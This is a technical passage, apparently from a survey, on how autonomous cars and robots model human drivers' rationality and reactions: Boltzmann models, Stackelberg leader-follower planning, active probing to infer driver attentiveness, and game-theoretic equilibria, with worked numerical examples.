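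Real steering and braking are continuous, so the sum in the denominator becomes an integral, usually one without an exact solution. One remedy is to sum over a finite sample of possible trajectories. Bobu and colleagues do this, and warn that the choice of sample can significantly change what the robot infers. The other common remedy is the Laplace approximation, which Hu and Fisac's planner uses for prediction. For fitting, Chan and colleagues used a version by Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun. It treats the reward as quadratic around the demonstrated action, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one:

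log P ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π

Here g and H are the first and second derivatives of β · R_H at the demonstrated action, and d is the number of dimensions of that action. The first term penalises weights under which the person could easily have done better. The second favours weights under which small deviations would have sharply reduced the reward. The search for the best weights can stop at a local optimum. Chan and colleagues avoided this by starting the search from the true weights, which are unknown for real drivers.

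### Why choices alone cannot reveal β

β appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the reward, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, put it in terms of stakes: a very rational player with little to gain looks the same as an erratic player with a lot to gain. The 88 brakes in 100 show that β times the advantage of braking is about 2, but not how to divide the 2 between them.

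When a person makes choices over several steps, more than one reward can explain them, even when β is known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the changes to a reward that leave Boltzmann behaviour the same. One of them, potential shaping, amounts to giving the person a bonus for entering a state and taking it back when they leave. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this ambiguity affects only some predictions about new circumstances. A designer who fits a reward to motorway driving should therefore test it separately on city streets.

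The planner needs only the product of β and the reward to predict reactions in familiar situations and to compute the information gain. The separate values of β and the reward matter when the designer reuses one without the other, for example by borrowing β from another study or adding the person's reward to the robot's own objective. Virk and colleagues separate them by convention, estimating the ratio of the weights to the noise and then fixing the length of the weight vector. If the assumed length is wrong, the noise estimate is wrong by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features is unaffected.

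This convention can distort predictions when the model includes several types of person. Scaling each type's weights separately would reduce the attentive driver's +2 to +1 but leave the distracted driver's −1 unchanged. If the types then shared a β of 1.5, the model would predict braking probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 instead of 0.88 and 0.27. It is safer to fit all the types with β set to 1 and leave their weights unscaled.

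Because scale and rationality are linked, people in the model also choose more reliably as rewards get larger, an odd consequence that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) criticises. If a designer fits β in calm traffic and gives collisions a very large penalty, the modelled driver will respond almost perfectly in an emergency, when real drivers have the least time to react.

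### Estimating β for a person or a moment

A designer who knows the reward can measure β. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β by giving people a reward to pursue, recording their choices and finding the value that made those choices most probable. In simulated grid worlds, five responses to each of four calibration rewards were enough to learn new rewards almost as well as with the true β. The common default of β = 1 did much worse when people were very noisy. Calibrating drivers is harder because a simulator study could pay participants for arriving early and fine them for crashes, but they might also care about comfort or politeness.

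Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because overestimating it led the robot to treat people's mistakes as evidence of what they wanted. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry, and with little data its method did best when it assumed people were noisier than they were. Erring towards a low β suits a robot that only interprets behaviour. But for a robot that also probes, a low β lowers the predicted value of every nudge in the table. A planner that assumed β = 0.25 would never nudge a driver whose true β was 4.

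A robot can also include β in the hidden state and estimate it during the encounter. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a joint belief over a pedestrian's goal and β. In the paper's shopping example, β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. After each step the person takes, the system uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every combination of goal and β. It makes predictions 125 times a second by simulating many possible paths in parallel on a graphics processor. The pedestrian's reward in the shopping example depends only on effort and the distance to the goal, so a probing planner would need to add a term for the robot.

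When β is uncertain, the planner should average the reaction probabilities over β before it calculates the information gain. If β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 4, the nudge gives 0.26 bits about attention. Averaging the two gains in the table would give 0.48 bits, which is too high because it assumes the robot will know which β applies when it interprets the reaction.

β can also vary with circumstances. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes it a function of the state, so that a driver could be noisier at a crowded junction than on an open road. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own β, and a value of 0 means that the person is ignoring that feature. In driving, this would be a natural way to describe distraction: a β of 0 for the distance to the robot's car and an ordinary value for staying in lane.

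Merker and colleagues use these values to choose questions by information gain, so their method closely resembles probing. The robot shows a person two possible arm movements, says which features to concentrate on and asks which movement the person prefers. In their user study, these instructions improved the rewards the robot learned. However, the robot assumes people follow the instructions and sets the other features' β to 0 without checking. A driver receives no instructions before a nudge, so a car would have to estimate those values itself.

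### People who are consistently suboptimal

The Boltzmann model assumes that the noise in a person's choices is independent at each step. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the reward is known, the model still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats the four detours as independent errors.

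Their alternative applies the exponential to whole policies. A policy π is a rule that gives the person's action probabilities in every state, and J(π) is its expected total reward:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Each observed action updates a belief over policies, so the model comes to predict the longer route. The space of policies is too large to search directly, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network, without human data, to generate varied but mostly sensible policies.

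The policy model was tested on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other players, although it had to adapt to each person within a game lasting less than three minutes. The reward was known in these tests, whereas a robot in a car would have to learn both the driver's habits and attentiveness from the same few reactions.

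Whether a driver's reactions are independent matters to a probing robot mainly at the second nudge. At β = 1, if the reactions are independent, seeing the driver brake twice raises the robot's belief in "attentive" from 0.5 to 0.91. If each driver always reacted to the same nudge in the same way, the second brake would add no information, and the belief would stay at 0.77, its value after the first brake. Real drivers are probably somewhere in between, so there is reason to vary the probe instead of repeating it.

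*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests a simpler way to represent habit. The person follows a default policy with some fixed probability and otherwise makes a Boltzmann choice. A habitual reaction therefore keeps a substantial probability even when it serves the person badly. The paper offers this model as an illustration and does not fit it to human data.

### Many ways to do the same thing

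The Boltzmann model treats similar options as separate choices, which can distort its predictions. If a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and both paths are equally good, each has a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the existing one, cuts the probability of going left to about 0.25.

Bobu and colleagues checked this with people choosing routes on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. With three on the right, 41% of the 37 participants who saw that version still went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%, and LESS, the alternative Bobu and colleagues propose, predicted 47.5%. The group was too small to show whether LESS is exactly right, but the Boltzmann prediction was clearly wrong.

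LESS divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar options there are:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

Here ξ is a trajectory and s measures how similar two trajectories' features are. A group of near-duplicates then counts as roughly one option.

The same problem can arise with a nudge. Suppose the designer lists three equally good ways to brake and only one way not to. At β = 1, the predicted probability that a distracted driver brakes rises from 0.27 to 0.52, and the nudge's information gain falls from 0.30 to 0.20 bits, even though the driver hasn't changed. LESS would bring the prediction back to about 0.27.

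Another solution is to split the decision in two. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses one β for the choice of strategy and another for how well the person carries it out. It scores each strategy by an average over simulated ways of executing it, so listing extra copies of an equally good manoeuvre does not make the strategy more probable. A driver model could likewise have one β for whether to yield and another for how smoothly to brake. Zandonati and colleagues built their system to infer tasks from demonstrations and did not test it on people's reactions to a robot.

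### Attitudes to risk

A Boltzmann model with β at 0 or above never gives the worse of two options the higher probability. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online what they would do at a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating had the better expected result, so the model would give stopping a probability of at most 50%, but most people chose to stop.

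Kwon and colleagues instead use Cumulative Prospect Theory, a model from behavioural economics. It adjusts rewards and probabilities to match how people perceive them, then applies the same exponential formula. Losses can count for more than equal gains, and small probabilities count for more than they should. The weight given to a probability p of a loss is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

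With δ = 0.69, for example, a driver treats a 5% chance of a collision as about 11%. The driver would therefore brake in response to a nudge more often than the Boltzmann model predicts, even when the danger is slight.

The risk-aware model matched people's choices at the yellow light more closely, but it has five extra parameters, and Kwon and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same choices they had used to fit it. Better evidence comes from a study in which ten people each stacked cups with a robot arm. They could build a stable tower for a guaranteed 20 points or an unstable one that earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, although the unstable one earned 21 points on average. The robot often reached for the cup the person wanted when it used the Boltzmann model, and the person and robot finished sooner when it used the risk-aware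 model.

On average, these people lost only one point by making the supposedly irrational choice. In the driving survey, when one option was much better than the other, people picked it 93% of the time. Attitudes to risk therefore matter most when the options are close in value. A designer with too little data to fit the extra parameters can avoid such choices by using nudges to which each type of driver has a clearly best response.

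## Modelling the person as a follower who best responds

A driver deciding whether to brake cares about where the robot's car is going as well as where it is now. A response model therefore needs some assumption about how much of the robot's plan the driver knows. The leader-follower model assumes that the driver knows all of it. The robot, as leader, commits to a plan u_R. The person, as follower, sees the plan, treats it as fixed and chooses the best response:

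u_H*(x, u_R, θ) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ)

The robot can work out this response in advance, so it chooses the plan that will be best for itself once the person has responded:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R, θ))

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it to describe a dominant firm that sets its output before its rivals do.

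If several responses are equally good for the follower, the model needs a rule for choosing between them. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a common one, in which the follower picks whichever response suits the leader best. This is optimistic for a merging car, because it assumes that a driver who doesn't care either way will always make room.

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains why a designer might prefer this model to a full game in which each side tries to influence the other. The full game is intractable, it usually has many equilibria with no way to tell which one the person is using, and it describes everyday human decisions poorly. A best response needs only one optimisation on the person's side.

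The follower doesn't have to plan as far ahead as the robot. In a handover task that Dragan describes, people tended to grasp an object in whatever way was comfortable at that moment, even if they then had to twist an arm or change grip to put it down. The robot predicted this short-sighted response and held the object so that the comfortable grasp also suited the rest of the task.

### How the 2016 planner finds a probe

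Sadigh and colleagues built their probing planner on an earlier one, described in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), which influenced other drivers but had no hidden state to learn. A later overview of the work, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the approach a two-player leader-follower game. The probing version repeats four steps:

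1. For each type of driver θ, the planner finds the steering and acceleration that would maximise that type's reward over the next N time steps if the robot carried out a candidate plan.
2. It puts these predicted reactions into Bayes' rule and computes the entropy of the belief at the end of the plan.
3. It averages this entropy over the types, weighted by the current belief, and adjusts the plan to make the average smaller.
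4. The robot carries out the beginning of the plan, updates its belief using the driver's real reaction, and plans again.

One optimisation is nested inside another, because every adjustment to the robot's plan changes each driver's best response. Solving the inner problem again for every small adjustment would be slow. Sadigh and colleagues instead calculate how the best response shifts, using implicit differentiation. At a best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero:

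∂R_H/∂u_H = 0

This has to remain true as the robot's plan changes. Differentiating it with respect to u_R gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and therefore

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The 2016 paper prints the two factors in the opposite order. The order makes no difference when each control is a single number, but the inverse has to come first when the controls are vectors.

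Suppose the robot drifts u_R metres towards the next lane and the driver brakes at u_H m/s². The driver's reward is −u_H² − w(4u_R − u_H)². The first term penalises braking, and the second, weighted by w, penalises failing to brake in proportion to the drift. The second derivative with respect to u_H is −2(1 + w) and the mixed derivative is 8w, so the formula gives a best response that grows by 4w / (1 + w) for each metre of drift. An attentive driver with w = 3 brakes at 3 m/s² per metre, and a distracted driver with w = 1/3 brakes at 1 m/s² per metre. A drift of half a metre would produce reactions of 1.5 and 0.5 m/s², and a larger drift would separate the two types further.

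The optimiser can miss this probe if it starts from a plan with no drift. At that point both types have the same best response and the slope of the predicted information gain is zero, so a gradient-based search may not move. An implementer should start the search from several plans. The formula also tracks only small changes around one best response. An attentive driver might slow down if timid or speed up if aggressive, as Sadigh and colleagues note, and a small change in the robot's plan could switch someone from one response to the other without the gradient indicating it beforehand.

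Sadigh and colleagues also include the robot's ordinary task reward in their score, which covers avoiding collisions, to keep the robot from probing dangerously. The weight λ multiplies this reward instead of the information gain, so a larger λ means less probing. They chose λ by experiment and describe the balance between learning and acting as unsolved.

### Exact predictions and noisy updates

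Because the planner predicts exact best responses but updates its belief with the Boltzmann model, it can miscalculate how much a probe will reveal. In the merging example, it predicts that an attentive driver always brakes after a nudge and a distracted driver never does. It then updates its belief using braking probabilities of 0.9 for an attentive driver and 0.2 for a distracted one. The last column gives the correct information gain if drivers brake with those probabilities.

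| Number of nudges | Information gain the planner predicts (bits) | Correct information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The prediction is nearly right for one nudge, because both calculations have the same two possible beliefs and differ only slightly in how likely each one is. With two nudges, the planner leaves out the cases where the driver brakes once and fails to brake once. These make up a quarter of all cases, and they leave the robot with a belief of 0.36, almost as undecided as when it started. The planner leaves out more of these mixed reactions as the plan gets longer.

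This planner can also underestimate how much a probe will reveal. At β = 1, the hard cut-in from the previous section provides 0.14 bits, but the planner would predict only 0.02. Braking is the best response for both types, so it predicts that everyone will brake. About 27% of distracted drivers would fail to brake, however, and that would reveal a lot about their type. Exact prediction therefore overestimates the value of repeating a nudge and underestimates the value of probes that rely on people's lapses. Sampling reactions from the noisy model, as Hu and Fisac do, avoids both errors but takes more computation.

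### Fitting the two types of driver

To fit the model of an attentive driver, Sadigh and colleagues recorded people driving in a simulator alongside several automated cars that followed precomputed routes. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, with Levine and Koltun's approximation, to estimate the weights in the driver's reward function. The reward features covered limits on steering and acceleration, the road's edges, the lane centre, speed and closeness to other cars.

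The distracted driver model uses the attentive driver's weights, with the ones for avoiding collisions lowered by hand rather than fit to data. The modelled driver knows exactly what the robot is going to do but cares less about hitting it. A real driver looking at a phone cares about a collision as much as anyone, but reacts late or not at all. The model could equally well describe an aggressive driver, so a robot that uses it can't tell aggression from inattention.

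The size of the reduction also determines how far apart the two predicted reactions are. If the distracted driver's w in the braking example were 1 instead of 1/3, a half-metre drift would produce braking of 1.0 m/s² instead of 0.5, which would halve the gap to the attentive driver's 1.5. A designer who chooses w therefore also sets the value of a nudge. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for each type may be hard to obtain and inaccurate. Fitting each type to its own recordings, which their paper also describes, would be better.

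### The study with eight drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on eight people aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years' driving experience. They drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the attentive condition they watched the road and tried to avoid collisions, and in the distracted condition they played a game on a phone. Each person drove under both conditions with a robot that probed and with one that only observed, in counterbalanced order.

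In the three scenarios, the probing car nudged into the person's lane on a highway, braked in front of them on a highway, or inched forward at an intersection. The passive car stayed in its lane, kept driving or waited, respectively.

The robot assigned "attentive" a mean probability of 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages combine the probing and passive runs, so they show that the belief moved in the right direction but do not measure the benefit of probing. The evidence for that benefit is that the active robot assigned a higher probability to "attentive" than the passive robot did when the driver was attentive, and a lower one when the driver was distracted. The robot also changed its behaviour as it learned. With distracted drivers, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and even backed up.

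These results make it credible that young drivers in a simulator react differently to a nudge when watching the road than when playing a game, and that even a rough model can detect the difference. Eight drivers are too few to show reliably how often the robot would be wrong. Even if it had classified all eight correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 30%. The paper reports very strong statistical significance, with an F-statistic of 3,080 for attentive against distracted drivers. A value that large probably means the analysis counted many moments from each drive as separate observations, although moments from the same drive are far from independent.

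The participants also knew that a crash would not hurt them, and Sadigh and colleagues did not ask whether they minded being probed. The 2018 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, adds an analysis of the robot's reward and reports that active estimation improved the robot's efficiency. A designer who wanted to rely on these probes would still need to test a larger and more varied group of drivers and report each person's results separately.

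### Separating rival hypotheses

In control research, inverse learning means inferring people's objectives from their behaviour. It is called active when the learner chooses actions that make the behaviour more revealing. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) consider a robot leader with a short list of hypotheses about a follower. In their model, the follower tries to track some function of the leader's trajectory without too much effort. Each hypothesis specifies what the follower tracks and how it weighs accuracy against effort.

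The follower is noisy, and its predicted position and speed at each moment form a Gaussian distribution. The leader's plan changes the mean ξ of this distribution but not its covariance Λ. For two hypotheses i and j, Ward and colleagues measure the difference between the predicted trajectories as

D_ij = Σ_t (ξ_i − ξ_j)ᵀ (Λ_i⁻¹ + Λ_j⁻¹) (ξ_i − ξ_j)

A gap between the means counts for more when the follower is predictable. The leader then chooses the plan that maximizes the smallest D_ij, to avoid leaving any two hypotheses hard to tell apart. Standard software handles the resulting problem efficiently, although the solution may be only locally optimal.

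In the braking example, a noisily rational driver with β = 1 would have a variance of 0.125 if attentive and 0.375 if distracted. A half-metre drift gives D = 10.7, and a full metre gives 42.7. Information gain cannot exceed 1 bit when there are only two types, but D keeps growing with the size of the probe. The leader will therefore make the largest probe that its limits and other costs allow, even when a smaller one would be enough to tell the types apart. D also doesn't depend on the current belief, so the leader may try to separate two hypotheses that it has already ruled out.

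Ward and colleagues tested the method in two simulated games. In one, a rover followed one of three leading rovers, and the method sent the leaders in different directions to find out which one it was following. In the other, a driving assistant suggested a trajectory to a driver who might drive slower than suggested, at the suggested speed or faster. Across 100 simulations, the belief about which leader the rover was following converged orders of magnitude closer to the truth than it did with random trajectories. In the driving game, the advantage became significant only after about six seconds, partly because the road's edges limited what the assistant could suggest.

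Random movement is a weak baseline, and a planner that maximised information gain would have been harder to beat. The simulated leader also sent its planned trajectory to the follower at every step, so the follower knew the plan. That is realistic for a driving assistant that displays a suggested route, but not for a stranger's car in the next lane. The method also leaves out collision avoidance, which any version for a merging car would need.

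### Learning a continuous parameter

A list of hypotheses is too coarse for estimating how strongly a person dislikes braking. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) treats θ as a set of unknown numbers in the follower's cost function. The follower is noisily rational and chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(−β · cost). After every round, the leader re-estimates θ as the value θ̂ that makes all the responses so far most probable.

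To choose the next action, the leader uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a response depends on the parameters:

F(u_R | θ̂) = E[ ∇_θ log P(u_H | u_R, θ) · ∇_θ log P(u_H | u_R, θ)ᵀ ], evaluated at θ̂

With several parameters, F is a matrix, and the leader needs a single number to maximise. Chen and colleagues consider its trace, its determinant (raised to a power) and its smallest eigenvalue. Maximising the trace is not in general equivalent to minimising the total variance of the estimates, although they describe it that way. With two parameters, a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0 has a larger trace than one with entries 4 and 4, but the first provides no information about one of the parameters. The determinant and the smallest eigenvalue are both larger for the second matrix.

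The calculation is simplest when costs are quadratic. If the follower's cost is ½u_HᵀQ(θ)u_H + u_HᵀRu_R, the response is Gaussian:

mean = −Q(θ)⁻¹Ru_R, covariance = Q(θ)⁻¹ / β

For a single braking control, let the cost be ½qu_H² − ru_Ru_H, where q is the driver's unknown dislike of braking and r is the known strength of the driver's reaction to a drift. The average response is ru_R/q, and the Fisher information about q is

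βr²u_R² / q³ + 1 / (2q²)

The first term grows with the square of the robot's drift. The second is what the robot learns from the spread of the driver's responses even without drifting. With β = 1, r = 4 and q = 2, the total is 0.125 with no drift and 0.625 with a half-metre drift. After 20 responses, the standard error of q would be roughly 0.63 without the drift and 0.28 with it.

Fisher information describes only the area around the current estimate, so a robot using it can choose a poor probe early on, when that estimate may be far from the truth. Information gain avoids this problem by averaging over the whole belief, but it is usually harder to compute.

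Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate converges in probability to the true parameters as the number of rounds grows. They also prove this for a second method, which subtracts a weighted Fisher term from the leader's expected cost and shrinks the weight towards zero over time. With quadratic costs, and under one further technical condition, the leader's action also converges to the one it would choose if it knew the follower's cost. These results depend on several assumptions:

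- The leader knows β.
- The true parameters lie inside the range that the leader considers, and they stay fixed.
- Different parameters produce different response probabilities for every action the leader could take.

The last assumption excludes the merging example, where staying in lane produces the same response from both types. It also means that a leader who never probed deliberately would eventually learn the follower's type, so probing can only speed up the learning. Consistent with this, in 300 simulated runs of 100 rounds each, the exploring leader did better early on, but the leader without exploration eventually caught up. A merging car has time to probe each driver only a few times, so the early advantage matters most, but the proofs give no guarantee for a small number of rounds.

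A wrong β can invalidate the result. If the leader sets β at twice its true value and never drifts, its estimate of q will settle at half the true value, however many responses it sees. Larger drifts reduce the error, because the average response does not depend on β.

### People who don't know the plan or don't want to follow

Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, make two objections to treating human drivers as pure followers. First, followers must predict the automated car's behaviour accurately, which is hardly realistic. Second, the model assumes people fully accommodate the car, but real drivers may try to influence it.

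Real drivers don't know the robot's plan in advance, which affects when they react. Suppose the robot plans to drive straight for one second and then nudge. In the planner that Sadigh and colleagues describe, the modelled driver knows the whole plan and may start braking before the nudge begins, which a real driver can't do. If the robot uses the same model to interpret the driver's behaviour, it may take the lack of early braking as a sign of distraction.

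People can learn what to expect from a robot only by interacting with it. In an experiment reported in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), participants repeatedly met an automated car at a turn. Before each encounter, they estimated the probability that the car would stop. The experimenters could then compare the car's actual return with the return it would have had with a follower who knew its strategy. A designer could use the same kind of survey to check how much of a robot's plan people anticipate.

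An attempt to lead can fail even when the other driver knows the plan, because that driver may refuse to go along with it. In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) simulated a lane change in which Car 1 wanted to merge ahead of Car 2, and Car 2 preferred not to yield. They varied each car's assumption about which of them was the leader. Runs were capped at 10 seconds, and failed runs were counted as taking the full 10.

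| Assumption about who leads | What the cars attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Both assume Car 1 | Car 1 merges ahead and Car 2 yields | 6.25 s |
| Both assume Car 2 | Car 1 merges behind and Car 2 continues | 4.87 s |
| Each assumes itself | Car 1 merges ahead and Car 2 continues | 9.89 s |
| Each assumes the other | Car 1 merges behind and Car 2 yields | 10.0 s |

The cars almost never completed the manoeuvre safely when each assumed that it was leading, and neither achieved its aim when each deferred to the other. Both cars were computer-controlled and kept their assumptions, whereas a human driver would probably give up on leading before a crash. But the simulation shows that two sensible plans can be dangerous together. Engineers still often decide the roles by hand. In the 2026 hardware test, for example, a binary input set whether the controller treated its own car as the leader.

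Receding-horizon planning, which Dragan recommends, is the usual defence against wrong predictions, because the robot soon replans. There is some evidence that this helps even when the model of the person is crude. In a study with 234 online participants, a person and a robot shared the task of visiting a set of targets. The robot always assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each target the person reached than when it kept its original plan.

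A shorter horizon also reduces how much of the robot's plan the person is assumed to know in advance. If each step is long enough for a driver to see the robot move and react, the leader-follower order can be quite accurate within that step. But replanning updates the robot's position and belief while leaving its response model unchanged. If the model wrongly predicts that drivers will accommodate every nudge, each new plan will repeat the error. A very short horizon will also miss reactions that take several steps to develop.

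Adding noise to the follower's response allows for a driver who misreads the robot's plan, but the follower is still most likely to do whatever is best given that plan. A driver who deliberately closes the gap to make the robot back off is behaving systematically, and lowering β to add more noise would represent this as general unpredictability.

### Followers who adapt only partly

Another approach is to model a follower who is still learning the rewards. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, assume that the person best responds to their beliefs about the rewards, which may be wrong. Each time the robot takes an action, the person learns the true rewards for that action with probability α, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions. The hidden state therefore includes what the person knows, which the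 robot can change by acting.

They tested the model on a task in which a person and a robot cleared a table over three rounds. The robot could stay idle, pick up the closest bottle or pick up both bottles. People did not know that the robot would knock a bin off the table if nobody moved it, or that the far bottle was too heavy for the robot unless someone emptied it. The score was the number of objects in the bins:

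| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With α = 0.9, a robot that assumes complete adaptation expects one failure to teach the person everything, so it starts with the closest bottle, where a failure loses less reward. It then tries both, expecting a total of 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But dropping the bin does not show the person that the far bottle is too heavy. If people learn only about the action they have seen, the second round scores 0 and the expected total is 4.6. A robot that assumes partial adaptation tries both bottles from the start, scoring 0 in the first round but expecting 7.56 overall.

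In the 60-participant experiment, teams with the partial-adaptation robot scored 42% higher on average than teams with the complete-adaptation robot. The advantage was 52% when the robot also found out after each round whether the person had learned. The model's predictions were only roughly right. It predicted that 90% of people would have learned to empty the bottle by the second round, but 73% had, and a few emptied it before they had seen the robot fail. The designers chose α by judgement, and Nikolaidis and colleagues warn that it depends on the task and the people.

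A driver may not yet recognise a probing car's nudge as a request to merge. They might not respond to the first nudge, but respond to the second because they learned from the first. A planner with a fixed response model would treat the initial lack of response as evidence that the driver is distracted.

However, the people clearing the table shared the robot's goal, so partial adaptation addresses the objection that people don't know what the robot will do, but not the objection that they may want to go first. Geary and colleagues point out that the choice of leader doesn't matter if the rewards produce the same outcome either way. A designer can check this by solving the model with the robot leading and again with the person leading. If the predicted reactions differ, the robot should treat the person's role as part of θ. A nudge may not be enough to identify that role, because a driver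 who insists on going first and a driver who hasn't looked up may both fail to brake. The insistent driver may speed up, though, so the response model should predict acceleration as well as braking.

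## Modelling the interaction as a game with mutual anticipation

Two equally attentive drivers who want the same things can react to a robot's nudge in opposite ways. One slows down because they expect the robot to go first, and the other keeps going because they expect it to wait. Each driver is doing what is best given what they expect, and equilibrium models can represent both reactions. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player moves first, and each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

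### Two equilibria in one merge

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the robot's payoff and the second is the person's. The robot's payoffs come from the earlier merging example, but they now depend on whether the person yields.

| | Person yields | Person keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Robot merges | 10, −2 | −30, −30 |
| Robot waits | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

"Robot merges, person yields" is an equilibrium because the robot's payoff would fall from 10 to 0 if it waited instead, and the person's would fall from −2 to −30 if they kept going. "Robot waits, person keeps going" is another, because the robot's payoff would fall from 0 to −30 if it merged, and the person's would fall from 0 to −2 if they yielded. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. The person yields with probability 0.75 and the robot merges with probability 1/15, so 70% of the time the robot waits while the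 person yields.

Even if the robot knew both players' rewards exactly, it therefore could not predict from them alone how the person would react. A driver who expects to yield sees a nudge as the start of a merge and brakes, while a driver who expects the robot to wait assumes it will give up and keeps going.

Suppose half of all drivers are distracted and brake after 20% of nudges. The attentive half is split evenly between drivers who expect to yield, who brake after 90% of nudges, and drivers who expect the robot to wait, who brake after 10%. A nudge then gives only 0.07 bits of information about whether a driver is attentive, compared with 0.40 in the original example. If the driver doesn't brake, the robot's belief that the driver is attentive falls to 0.38 instead of 0.11.

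The nudge still gives 0.34 bits about which of the three types the driver is, mostly by revealing whether the driver expects to yield. If the driver brakes once, the robot's belief that the driver is the type that expects to yield rises from 0.25 to 0.64. A second brake raises it to 0.90 if the reactions are independent. If only that type would yield to a merge, the robot needs a belief of at least 0.75 to merge, so it should nudge twice. A planner can work this out only if θ includes the equilibrium the person expects.

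### Feedback strategies and repeated linear-quadratic games

Used as a response model, the table predicts the same human action whatever the robot does, because each player picks an action without seeing the other's. The planner therefore has no reason to probe. A feedback equilibrium avoids this problem because each player's strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible state. A nudge changes the state, and the person's rule then gives the reaction, even if the nudge was not part of the equilibrium.

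Feedback equilibria are usually intractable to compute, but there is an exact solution when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. A one-step example shows why. Take the attentive driver from the previous section, who brakes at 3 m/s² for each metre that the robot drifts. Let the robot's cost be (u_R − 1)² + (u_R − u_H/6)², so it would like to drift 1 metre but also to match its drift to the room that the driver's braking opens up. Its best drift is then 0.5 + u_H/12. The equilibrium is where both rules hold at once, with a drift of 0.67 metres and braking of 2 m/s². Quadratic costs make both best responses linear, so finding the equilibrium means solving two linear equations. (A robot that led would drift 0.8 metres, because it would count on the extra braking.)

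Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, apply this to realistic motion by solving a series of approximate games:

1. Choose starting strategies for all the players and simulate the resulting motion.
2. Around that motion, approximate the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic.
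3. Solve the approximate game exactly, working backwards from the last time step.
4. Move each strategy a small part of the way towards the solution, and repeat until the motion stops changing.

If the method converges, each player i has a strategy of the form

u_i = û_i − P_i (x − x̂)

where û_i and x̂ are the planned control and state. The matrix P_i sets how strongly the player corrects for any departure from the plan. A probing planner needs the person's P_i, because it predicts their reaction when the robot strays from the expected path. The prediction is reliable only near the planned motion, so a large probe may call for a new solution.

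The method is not guaranteed to converge, and its result may not be an equilibrium of the original game. According to *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024), later work proved that the results approximately satisfy the first-order conditions for a feedback equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain much by changing strategy very slightly.

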